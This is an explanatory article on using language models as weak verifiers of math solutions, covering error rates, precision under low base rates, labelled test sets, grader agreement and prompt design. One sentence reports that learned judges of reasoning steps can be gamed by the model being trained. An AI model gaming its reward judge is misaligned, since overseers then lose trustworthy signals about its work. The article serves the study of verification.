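# Using language models as weak verifiers of solutions to hard problems

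## What a weak verifier is and how its verdicts are scored

A language model can both write solutions and check them. Given a problem, an attempted solution and the question "is this correct?", it returns a judgement within seconds or minutes, at a small fraction of the cost of an expert's time. The judgement is often wrong, so researchers call such a checker a weak verifier. Most of the work in using one is finding out how often it errs, in which direction, and how far to trust its answer.

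*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a school problem that asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. Suppose a model calls the numerator x, writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, then 5x = 6x − 7, and concludes that x = 7. A second model receives the problem, this attempt and a short prompt, such as the one *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used with fifteen models. That prompt tells the model to judge impartially, look for mistakes, explain its judgement, and end with the label "correct" or "incorrect". A good reply points out that twice 3x − 7 is 6x − 14, so the numerator is 14, and ends with "incorrect". A bad reply, in much the same tone, accepts the algebra and ends with "correct".

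The model that wrote the algebra is the *solver*, though a solver can also be a person. Its reasoning and final answer are the *candidate solution*. The second model is the *weak verifier*, and its *verdict* is its final label, either accept or reject. Some verifiers instead return a number between 0 and 1, which becomes a verdict once someone picks a cut-off.

A *strong check* is a judgement that takes more resources than the weak verifier's verdict and that people would trust over it if the two disagreed. It might be an expert reading line by line, or a proof in a language such as Lean, where a computer program checks every inference. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) also separate weak from strong by resources and trust, and their mathematics treats the strong check as always correct, which is an idealisation. The system in *LeanSide* (2026) uses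 Lean to check proofs in ordinary prose, and it very rarely passed a flawed one. But when experts reviewed 137 proofs from its user studies, they found that it had marked 11 of the 56 fully correct ones as containing an error.

The verifier in the example saw only the problem and the candidate solution, which makes its judgement *reference-free*. Zhou and colleagues have a separate prompt for judging with the known answer, which they use when their answer-matching software fails. It supplies the correct answer and mainly has the model check whether the solver's answer is mathematically equivalent. Wei (2025) remarks in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the final answer to a competition problem is trivial with an answer key. For a proof, the nearest thing to a key is a *marking scheme*, a list of the points a solution must establish, with the credit for each. General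 grading rules help less because they contain nothing specific to the problem being judged. For example, a prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) passes any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7 and forbids skipping heavy algebra. An unsolved problem has no key and usually no marking scheme, so the judging has to be reference-free.

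### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A verifier can accept an incorrect solution (a *false acceptance*, or false positive) or reject a correct one (a *false rejection*, or false negative). Counting these errors takes some independent source of truth, either an answer key that the verifier does not see or a strong check. Suppose a solver writes 100 solutions to hard problems, 10 of them correct, and the verdicts fall out like this:

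| | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| Rejected | 1 | 63 | 64 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts, here 27 out of 90, or 30%. The *true negative rate* (TNR) is one minus the FPR, here 70%. The *base rate* is the share of solutions in the batch that are correct, here 10%. *Precision* is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, here 9 out of 36, or 25%.

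So three out of four acceptances are mistakes, even though the verifier recognises nine good solutions in ten and catches most of the bad ones. The cause is the size of the columns. There are nine times as many incorrect solutions as correct ones, and 30% of a large pile outweighs 90% of a small one. Writing b for the base rate,

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR).

The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 3 here, so odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, a probability of one in four. With the same two rates, precision would be 75% if half the batch were correct and about 3% if only one solution in a hundred were.

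Zhou and colleagues gave their verifiers four correct and four incorrect solutions to each problem wherever they could, for a base rate of one half. This is a sensible way to estimate TPR and TNR, but precision measured on such a sample would not carry over to a batch in which correct solutions are rare.

Rejections look much more reliable than acceptances in the table. Only 1 of the 64 rejected solutions was correct, so an expert who reads just the 36 accepted ones skips nearly two thirds of the work and misses one correct solution.

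Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides most of this. The verifier above scores 72%, while a program that rejected everything unread would score 90%. Many studies therefore report *balanced accuracy*, the average of TPR and TNR, which is 80% for the verifier and 50% for the program. In *Hard2Verify*, a test of how well models check solutions to olympiad-level problems, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) also report the harmonic mean of the two rates, 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR), which drops towards zero if either rate does. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced accuracy of 54% on individual steps and a harmonic mean of 18%, which together imply rates of about 98% and 10%. The higher rate is the TPR, since Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker verifiers in their test accepted nearly every step, good or bad.

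*Verifier gain* measures how much a verifier improves on having none. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define it in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* as the verifier's precision minus the solver's own accuracy. In the table it is 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points. In the long run, someone who kept drawing new solutions until the verifier accepted one would be right 15 percentage points more often than someone who took the first solution.

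### Is checking easier than solving?

People use models as weak verifiers in the hope that checking takes less ability than solving, so that a model can usefully judge work it could not have produced. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, simply assert that verification is in general the simpler task. Factoring is an example. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, a solver working by hand might try the primes in order until the twenty-fourth, 89, divides it. Checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. The gap in effort widens quickly as the numbers get longer.

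Sudoku works the same way, and so does the fraction problem. Substituting 7 gives a denominator of 14, and 7/14 is not 2/5, so no algebra is needed to reject 7 as the answer. Computer scientists put problems like these in a class called NP, in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a fast procedure can confirm, however hard the certificate was to find. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) draws a loose analogy between this class and some of the tasks people give to language models. In the analogy, the right extra context serves as the certificate and can make checking efficient even where finding the answer is hard.

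Many tasks have no such shortcut. Wei's examples include adding two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as long to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay, which can take longer than writing it. Lu and colleagues measured larger gains from verification on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual recall. Their explanation is that confirming a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as supplying it.

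Long arguments in prose are awkward to verify, and they are also where people most want help. A fully formal proof is a certificate in the strict sense, since a program can confirm each line. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) points out that mathematicians writing in prose leave out routine algebra and elementary deductions to keep the text readable. The verifier has to fill these gaps, which takes some problem solving, and decide whether each missing step really was routine. It is also harder to establish that a proof is right than that it is wrong, because pointing to one bad step can be enough to refute a proof, while confirming it requires checking every step.

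Strong checks can take a lot of expert labour. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours of human work to grade 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in all, even though the annotators had the official solutions. That averages more than two and a half hours per solution, including rounds of review. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the solvers, took at most about 15 minutes to write one. Expert hours and machine minutes are not directly comparable, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that checking is easier than solving.

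The same study also reports a more encouraging result. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked their own solutions, and on all but a few problems the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had got right as a solver. Pandit and colleagues take this as grounds for some optimism, but the result is easier to achieve than it looks. A verifier that accepted every step would agree with the experts exactly as often as the steps were correct, so the two shares would be equal. To score higher, a model only has to reject more incorrect steps than correct ones. These models did catch some of their own mistakes, but the result doesn't show whether they could be trusted with a whole proof.

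### From trained verifiers to prompted ones

Researchers trained the early verifiers specifically for the job. Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, started from 8,500 grade-school word problems. A version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, an automatic check of the final answer labelled each one correct or incorrect, and a second model learned to predict the label. At test time this verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem, and the top one became the system's answer. This improved results roughly as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have. A known flaw was that the automatic check labelled a solution correct even if it reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Because a small verifier worked well with a much larger solver, Cobbe and colleagues suspected that it often relied on fairly coarse cues and did little thorough checking.

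Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a verifier to judge each step of a solution. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and a model built on GPT-4 learned to predict the labels. It scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with twenty steps at 98% each would score 67%. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, picking the best-scored of 100 solutions gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the two verifiers' training sets were quite different, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data.

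Much of this literature calls such systems "reward models", and *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) gives "verifiers" as another name for those that score complete solutions. Human step labels are expensive, so later work has looked for ways to avoid them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model only for correctly predicting whether the outcome is right, and the model learns to check steps in the reasoning it writes before its prediction.

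Meanwhile, general-purpose models became able to check solutions when prompted. An early example, *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022), had models score their own conclusions and used the scores to rank the answers. The common form is now the *generative verifier*, in which the model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues found that the best prompted models far outperformed the trained step-checkers. At locating the first wrong step in an olympiad solution, GPT-5 scored 70 on the harmonic mean described above and the best trained checker scored 37, where random guessing would score 50. Several smaller prompted models did worse than that trained checker, so the prompt alone does not explain the lead.

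The phrase "weak verifier" now covers both prompted judges and trained reward models. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) uses it this way, in contrast to human graders, Lean, and a hypothetical "oracle" that never errs. The paper's system, Weaver, pools many weak verifiers. Someone with solutions to check and no training data will normally use a prompted judge.

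### What people use the verdicts for

One use is screening, where the verifier filters out some solutions before experts read the rest. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an effort that applied AI screening in natural language, followed by human expert evaluation, to 700 conjectures marked as open in Thomas Bloom's database of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Another use is choosing one of many solutions that a solver has written to the same problem, as Cobbe and colleagues did. Researchers also use verifiers to grade benchmarks whose answers are too varied for a program to match against an answer key.

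Verdicts can also serve as rewards when a model is being trained to solve problems. A false acceptance does more damage here because the solver learns from it, whereas in screening it wastes some of an expert's time. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned judges of reasoning steps can be biased and open to gaming by the model being trained.

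## Deciding what counts as correct and measuring the verifier

To count false acceptances, someone must first decide which solutions are correct. This is mostly easy when the answer is a single number. But two careful experts can give the same prose proof opposite labels, without either making a mathematical mistake, because they require different things of it.

Suppose a problem asks what remainder the square of an odd number leaves on division by 8, with proof. A solver writes: "Let n = 2k + 1. Then n² = 4k(k + 1) + 1. So the remainder is 1." The answer and the algebra are right, but the conclusion follows only if 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8. The solver has shown only that it is a multiple of 4, which would also allow a remainder of 5. The missing step is that k and k + 1 are consecutive, so one of them is even. Whether a verifier should accept the proof depends on its *target*, the property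 that an acceptance should certify.

| Target | Right verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer matches | Accept | The remainder is 1 |
| Every step is valid | Accept, on a lenient reading | Nothing in the text is false, and the conclusion follows once the reader adds a familiar fact |
| The argument is complete | Reject | The solver never explains why k(k + 1) is even |
| It would earn full marks | Depends on the marking scheme | A scheme with one point for the evenness of k(k + 1) gives 6 out of 7 |

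Correctness is easiest to measure when it means matching a known final answer. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare solvers' answers to 400 olympiad problems with an answer key. A model helps because simple text matching would miss that "all real numbers except −4" and "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)" are the same answer. On 800 solutions that humans also graded, the model accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 right ones.

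The answer key can be wrong. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, audited the 4,428 problems of Omni-MATH, a widely used olympiad benchmark. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer, but GPT-5 mini, the verifier, had been instructed to trust the key and rejected it. Another 115 problems require a proof, for which the key may contain only something like "Yes, proven". Replacing the benchmark's original verifier with GPT-5 mini also changed which of five solvers came first.

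This target is too weak for proofs anyway, because wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer. Hard2Verify, the test set from Pandit and colleagues, uses a strict version of "every step is valid". Its annotators marked a step correct only if it was true, was sufficiently supported and did not rely on an earlier mistake. They marked 58% of the steps correct. A solution counts as correct only if all of its steps are, and only 42 of the 200 solutions met that standard. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were.

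Even a standard of "full marks" requires someone to choose a cutoff. The grading guide from Luong and colleagues has four ratings on the olympiad's seven-point scale: correct (7), almost (6, for minor errors), partial (1) and incorrect (0). The experts could also give any other whole number up to 7. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counts only a 7 as correct, whereas the prompt mentioned earlier, which passes anything from 5 upwards, would accept a proof with a minor error. Either cutoff can be reasonable. A contest may want the stricter one, but someone hoping for a proof of an open conjecture would be unwise to reject one over a minor omission.

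### A published definition of an error

A verifier's prompt has to turn the target into instructions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the full prompt text for a verifier built for problems where correct solutions are rare and experts have little time to read incorrect ones. The error-finding prompt defines an error as a concrete, specific mistake, such as an invalid inference, a theorem applied without its hypotheses, a miscalculation that affects what follows, a contradiction, or a proof of something other than what the question asked.

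Missing material is harder to classify, and the prompt has a two-part test for it. A gap counts as an error only if

1. the step is "load-bearing", meaning that the rest of the proof depends on it, and
2. a competent reader could not fill it in with standard methods.

The remainder proof depends on the missing step, but a competent reader could fill it in within seconds, so under this definition the verifier should accept. The prompt's examples of real errors include an unjustified inductive step, a "by symmetry" claim where the symmetry does not hold, a missing case, and a construction never shown to have the required properties. Under the prompt, the model should ignore typos, routine algebra, well-known theorems cited without proof, and mistakes in optional remarks.

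"Competent reader" and "standard methods" are still vague, since what is standard for a specialist may take someone else a week. Nie and colleagues therefore add a short policy for each test set to the prompt that decides whether a suspected error is serious. Suppose a solver states a true lemma that takes a page to prove, sketches a sensible way to prove it, and moves on. The Hard2Verify policy requires a rigorous olympiad solution, so the missing page is grounds for rejection. The policy for FirstProof-Eval, their set of research-level solutions, accepts expert sketches. Under it, the gap is minor if the route is coherent and the verifier has found no specific reason that it fails, even if a reader could not readily fill the gap. The policy for problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, is between these two in strictness. It excuses a gap that a competent reader can readily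 fill, unless the problem explicitly asked for the missing detail.

The people who label the test set must follow the same policy as the prompt. Otherwise the measured error rates will include disagreements about policy, which will remain even if the verifier gets better at mathematics.

### Building a labelled test set

Measuring TPR and FPR requires solutions with trustworthy labels, including plenty of incorrect ones. One way to get incorrect solutions is to collect what solvers write. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 problems from ten recent olympiads. They argue against editing mistakes into correct proofs, because inserted errors may not resemble those that models make, and because human and model prose can differ greatly in style.

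Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They drew a target grade at random for each new version and altered the proof so that it would lose the corresponding points, producing 48 solutions. Because the researchers know where each inserted error is and how many points it should lose, they can find out which kinds of mistake a verifier misses. When they had a model insert the errors instead, verifiers' grades agreed better with the reference grades, which suggests that machine-made errors were easier to grade. For estimating how a verifier will behave on a particular solver's work, solutions the solver actually wrote are the safer choice.

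Taking correct and incorrect solutions from different sources can inflate a verifier's score. In the Putnam set from Nie and colleagues, the 50 correct solutions are official ones and the 58 incorrect ones come from language models. A verifier could score well on this set by accepting solutions written in the official style, whether or not it can detect errors. Taking both kinds of solution from the same solvers, as Hard2Verify does, is better.

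The largest of these collections is IMO-GradingBench, from Luong and colleagues. It has 1,000 solutions that various internal Google models wrote to 30 difficult olympiad-style problems. Each solution has a human grade from 0 to 7, and the designers balanced the set so that the four ratings appear about equally often. If only a 7 counts as correct, about a quarter of the solutions are correct, and about a third of the rest are near misses with a 6. If a 6 also counts, the share of correct solutions roughly doubles.

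Labels also contain mistakes. Huang and colleagues found serious errors in some IMO-GradingBench proofs that had received full marks, and Nie and colleagues relabeled as incorrect five of the 42 solutions labeled correct in Hard2Verify. Under the original labels, a verifier that rightly rejected those five would have had a TPR of at most 88%.

The remaining choice is what share of the test set should be correct. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, regard an even split as ideal because it allows precise measurement of both rates. But a set assembled to be even may contain an unusual mix of wrong solutions, and the precision measured on it won't apply to a batch with few correct ones. A random sample of the solver's real output avoids both problems, but if one solution in a hundred is correct, a sample of 200 will contain about two correct ones, far too few to estimate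 the TPR. A sensible compromise is to start with a random sample, note its base rate, and then add correct solutions by the same solver until there are enough to estimate the TPR.

Estimating a verifier's true positive rate (TPR) precisely takes more correct solutions than people tend to expect. If a verifier accepts 9 of 10 correct solutions, a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) for its TPR runs from 60% to 98%. If it accepts 90 of 100, the interval runs from 83% to 94%. FirstProof-Eval has 35 correct solutions, so a verifier that may reject at most 5% of them can reject only one.

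### How closely experts agree

Two independent graders are the usual safeguard against bad labels, and how much they differ indicates roughly how precise the labels can be. Ospanov and colleagues report that their two annotators gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions, were within one point on 85%, and were within two on 94%. Their agreement, measured by *quadratic weighted kappa*, was 0.76.

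This measure compares the graders' disagreements with those expected by chance. First take the squared difference between the two grades for each solution and average it. Then work out the same average for random pairings, in which each of the first grader's marks could meet any of the second grader's. The kappa is

1 − (average squared difference, actual pairs) / (average squared difference, random pairs).

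Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because of the squaring, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

The kappa depends heavily on how spread out the grades are. Suppose one grader gives four proofs 0, 0, 7 and 7, and the other gives 0, 1, 7 and 6. The average squared difference is 0.5 for the actual pairs and 21.5 for random ones, so the kappa is 0.98. Now suppose the grades are 6, 6, 7, 7 and 6, 7, 7, 6. The average squared difference is again 0.5 for the actual pairs, but it is also 0.5 for random ones, so the kappa is 0. Collot and colleagues object to using kappa-type measures to choose a verifier, partly because of this sort of dependence and partly because agreement between raters is not the same as accuracy against the truth.

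A kappa of 0.76 therefore means that the annotators broadly agreed on which proofs were good and which were bad, but they might still disagree on a binary label. If only a 7 counts as correct, a one-point difference near the top of the scale flips the label, and one-point differences were common. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement between contest graders who make a binary decision. If the labels are that unreliable, a measured difference of two or three points between verifiers may be due to the labels.

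### From error rates to precision

The table shows the precision, reading load and accuracy at each base rate for the same verifier, which has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. The precision values come from the formula in the previous section.

| Base rate | Share accepted | Precision | Accepted solutions to read per correct one | Accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
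| 50% | 60% | 75% | 1.3 | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 36% | 25% | 4 | 72% | 90% |
| 1% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 34 | 70% | 99% |

These rates are realistic. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a plain instruction to check each proof in IMO-GradingBench, and it reached a TPR of 92%. Their combined score implies an FPR of about 34%.

When correct solutions are rare, lowering the FPR improves precision far more than raising the TPR. At a base rate of 1%, a verifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% has a precision of 2.9%. Raising the TPR to 100% would increase precision to only 3.3%, while halving the FPR to 15% would increase it to 5.7%. For half of the accepted solutions to be correct, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.9%. A verifier that does reasonably well on a balanced test set can therefore be nearly useless as a final judge of solutions to hard problems, though it may still be useful as a filter.

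Accuracy is a poor guide when correct solutions are rare, as the last two columns show. Ordinary F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, is also a poor guide because it ignores correct rejections and changes with the base rate. Here it falls from 82% to 39% to 6% while the verifier stays the same. In one example from Collot and colleagues, where 8.3% of the items were positive, accuracy and F1 were both higher for a judge that caught 57% of the positives than for one that caught 76%.

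Balanced accuracy is 80% in every row of the table, but this average can obscure a large gap between TPR and TNR. The harmonic mean of the two rates, which Pandit and colleagues call *balanced F1*, falls as the gap widens for a given average. On whole solutions in Hard2Verify, GPT-5 scored about 90% on both measures, while GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 59% and a balanced F1 of 34%.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing a verifier by balanced accuracy, and they make a good case for it when the goal is to compare how often different models do something. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, selecting by balanced accuracy found the verifier that best ranked the models 75% of the time, against 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The advice doesn't suit every use, as another of their examples shows. In a set of 1,000 items with 200 positives, one judge correctly flagged 50 positives and raised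 20 false alarms, while the other flagged 40 and raised none. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for the first judge, but someone who meant to act on every acceptance without checking it would want the second. Reporting TPR and FPR separately lets readers make that choice.

### Estimating how many solutions are really correct

People often want to know what share of a solver's answers is correct, as well as the verdict on each answer. The share that the verifier accepts is a biased estimate. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones (an FPR of 0.3), a solver that got everything wrong would appear to score 30%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work through this same pair of rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The acceptance rate is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above. It also shrinks differences between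 solvers, so one with 10 points more correct answers than another appears only 6 points better.

With known error rates, the correction is simple algebra. The acceptance rate is

b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR = FPR + b × (TPR − FPR),

and solving for b gives

b = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the verifier accepts 36% of a batch, the estimated base rate is (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.10, which matches the middle row of the table. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this formula the classic estimator of prevalence under measurement error. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, it assumes that the TPR is higher than the FPR, meaning the verifier does better than guessing.

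A smaller TPR − FPR, a difference known as Youden's J, also makes the estimate more fragile, because any error in the formula's numerator is divided by it. Suppose the TPR is estimated from 100 correct labelled solutions and the FPR from 100 incorrect ones, and the batch is so large that its acceptance rate is certain. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for small labelled sets then runs from 0 to about 22% for the true share. Most of this uncertainty comes from the FPR, so further labels should go mainly to incorrect solutions. Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb would label about three incorrect solutions for every correct one.

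The experts could instead label 200 solutions drawn at random from the batch, without using the verifier. If 20 were correct, the interval would run from 7% to 15%, which is much narrower. Lee and colleagues show that, when TPR and TNR are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected estimate to be better with the same number of labels, even with unlimited verdicts. The threshold is higher when the true share is far from one half. None of the seven models they tried on human preferences between chatbot replies was accurate enough. The correction is more attractive when the labels already exist and can be reused for many new batches.

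Reusing labels is safe if only the base rate changes, since the formula does not depend on the share of correct solutions in the labelled set. But TPR and FPR must stay the same, and they can shift even if nobody changes the model or the prompt. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions, 70% of near misses and 10% of other wrong solutions. On a test set like IMO-GradingBench, where a third of the wrong solutions are near misses, its FPR is 30%. In a new batch where only a tenth are near misses, its FPR is 16%. If 10% of that batch is correct, the verifier accepts 23.4% of it, and the formula gives an estimate of −11% correct. If half of the wrong solutions are near misses instead, the estimate is 25%.

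Comparisons between solvers are even less reliable, because a verifier may judge one solver's work more accurately than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions where Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The verifier, Mistral Large, could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (0.38). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 13 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared pair of error rates widened this apparent gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each solver gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

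Fiedler had more success with PPI++ (prediction-powered inference). It starts from the share of correct answers in a labelled sample of the solver's own output, then adjusts that figure according to how the verifier's acceptance rate on the whole batch differs from its rate on the sample. When the verdicts carry little information, the method relies mostly on the labels. It correctly put Gemma ahead on the biology questions, but overstated the lead at 15 points. The method needs a fresh set of labels for every solver. The sample must also resemble the batch, since Lee and colleagues found that the basic version of this method becomes biased when the two have different base rates.

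Even careful studies sometimes have to assume that error rates measured on a labelled sample hold for other data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether each of 65,704 pairs of peer-review items was similar. The error rates come from 164 labelled pairs, on which the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. None of the labelled pairs was between two human reviewers, and the paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the same rates hold for such pairs.

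Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing such scores say whether they are raw or corrected, give both error rates and J with intervals, and state whether different solvers shared one labelled set. A report comparing solvers should also include the difference in J between them. A small difference is only weak evidence that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions where the two models were practically tied, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

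## Writing the instructions and choosing what the verifier sees

Once there is a target and a labelled test set, the next step is to write the verification prompt, which usually has five parts: the task, a definition of error, a list of things to overlook, a rule for doubtful cases, and the material to judge. Changing any part can shift the TPR, the FPR or both, sometimes in a direction the writer didn't intend.

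### The parts of a prompt

The *task* states the target. If it vaguely mixes two targets, the model will interpret it in its own way. The task can also limit the model's role. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) compared five grading prompts to find an automatic grader that could supply rewards for a small model learning to write olympiad proofs. One of them, GIMO, casts the model as a verifier and forbids it to correct errors or fill gaps. This is a sensible precaution because a model that can solve the problem may supply a missing step without noticing and then approve the repaired proof.

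The *definition of error* determines what counts against a solution. One example is Nie and colleagues' two-part test for gaps, described in the previous section. The GIMO prompt instead separates critical errors, which break the chain of logic, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the argument is incomplete. After a gap, the model assumes the step is true and keeps checking, so the report shows whether the gap is the only problem or a false claim follows later.

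The *things to overlook*, commonly typos, routine algebra and unfamiliar methods, protect correct solutions from petty objections. Each one can also lead the model to accept a real error. In a proof that Ospanov and colleagues' experts graded 5 out of 7, Gemini 3 Pro noticed an off-by-one error in the indexing of a sum, treated it as a typo, and gave full marks. All 16 of its attempts gave the proof a 7. It did this without being told to ignore typos, so a prompt that does tell the model to ignore them should say when a typo is harmless, for instance when the later lines use the correct formula.

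The *rule for doubtful cases* specifies how the model should treat a step it can neither confirm nor refute. Many prompts leave this rule out, and the model then falls back on its default behavior.

The *material* is the problem, the candidate solution, and anything else that might help, such as a reference solution, a marking scheme, an example of a graded proof, or the papers the solution cites.

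### A lenient and a strict version

Here is a lenient prompt for judging proofs:

> Decide whether the solution below proves the stated result. Reject it only if you can point to a specific mistake that the conclusion depends on. If a short step is missing and a competent reader could supply it, treat it as present. Ignore typos, clumsy notation and unfamiliar methods. If you cannot decide whether a step is valid, accept it.

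And here is a strict version of the same prompt:

> Decide whether the solution below proves the stated result. Reject it if any step that the conclusion depends on is false, lacks an argument, or relies on a theorem you cannot confirm. Do not fill gaps yourself. Ignore typos only where the later lines use the correct formula. Allow unfamiliar methods, but check every step. If you cannot decide whether a step is valid, reject the solution.

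| Instruction | Version | What it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific mistake before rejecting | Lenient | False rejections that rest on vague suspicion |
| Treat short missing steps as present | Lenient | False rejections of terse but sound proofs |
| Accept when in doubt | Lenient | False rejections of steps the model can't follow |
| Do not fill gaps | Strict | False acceptances of incomplete proofs |
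| Reject theorems you cannot confirm | Strict | False acceptances of proofs that cite invented results |
| Reject when in doubt | Strict | False acceptances of errors the model half suspects |

The earlier proof about the square of an odd number never explains why k(k + 1) is even, so it should fail under the strict prompt but pass under the lenient one. Here the two prompts have different targets, so each needs its own labels.

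The rule for doubtful cases works differently. It leaves the target alone and trades one kind of mistake for the other. Suppose a verifier's private opinions of the solutions in a test set fall out like this:

| | Sure it is right | In doubt | Sure it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Incorrect solutions | 10% | 30% | 60% |

If the verifier accepts doubtful solutions, its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 40%. If it rejects them, the rates are 70% and 10%. In a batch where one solution in ten is correct, the stricter rule raises precision from 20% to 44%, but the verifier discards 30% of the correct solutions instead of 10%. Whether the stricter rule is better depends on how much a missed solution matters compared with an expert's time.

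Neither rule affects the 10% of incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts with high confidence. To catch those, the model would have to detect something it currently misses.

*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict verifier to score proofs of 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. The prompts include checks for false premises, unsupported citations and claims that the solver has not yet justified. Before the judging, a separate step compares each result that the proof cites from earlier work with the original statement. Three separate runs of GPT-5.5 then receive only the problem and the reorganised proof, and at least two must accept the proof.

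Strictness makes sense here because correct proofs are scarce. No system in the study produced accepted proofs for much more than a quarter of the theorems, even with five attempts at each. One of the researchers read ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is encouraging, but with only ten proofs, Wilson's 95% interval for precision extends down to about 72%. The audit covered only accepted proofs, so it doesn't measure how many correct ones the strict checks rejected.

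### Does strict wording make a verifier stricter?

It did in one study of ordinary exam grading. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six model configurations grade 28 students' answers to seven discrete mathematics questions under a strict policy and a lenient one. The strict policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. The lenient policy let the model give credit for valid ideas in imperfect notation, but not for reasoning the student had left out.

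The lenient policy brought the grades of all six configurations closer to the human grades. The average error per question fell from 2.2–2.5 points to 1.9–2.1. This is partly to be expected, since Sapkota and Murshed added the lenient policy after preliminary grading under the strict one was too harsh.

A verifier's scores can get closer to human scores on average without getting better at separating good work from bad. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lenient policy cut the average error in the exam totals from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation between its totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. If the policy had added the same number of points to every student's total, the correlation would not have changed. Both correlations are imprecise because there were only 28 students, and a 95% interval for the lower one runs from about −0.04 to 0.63.

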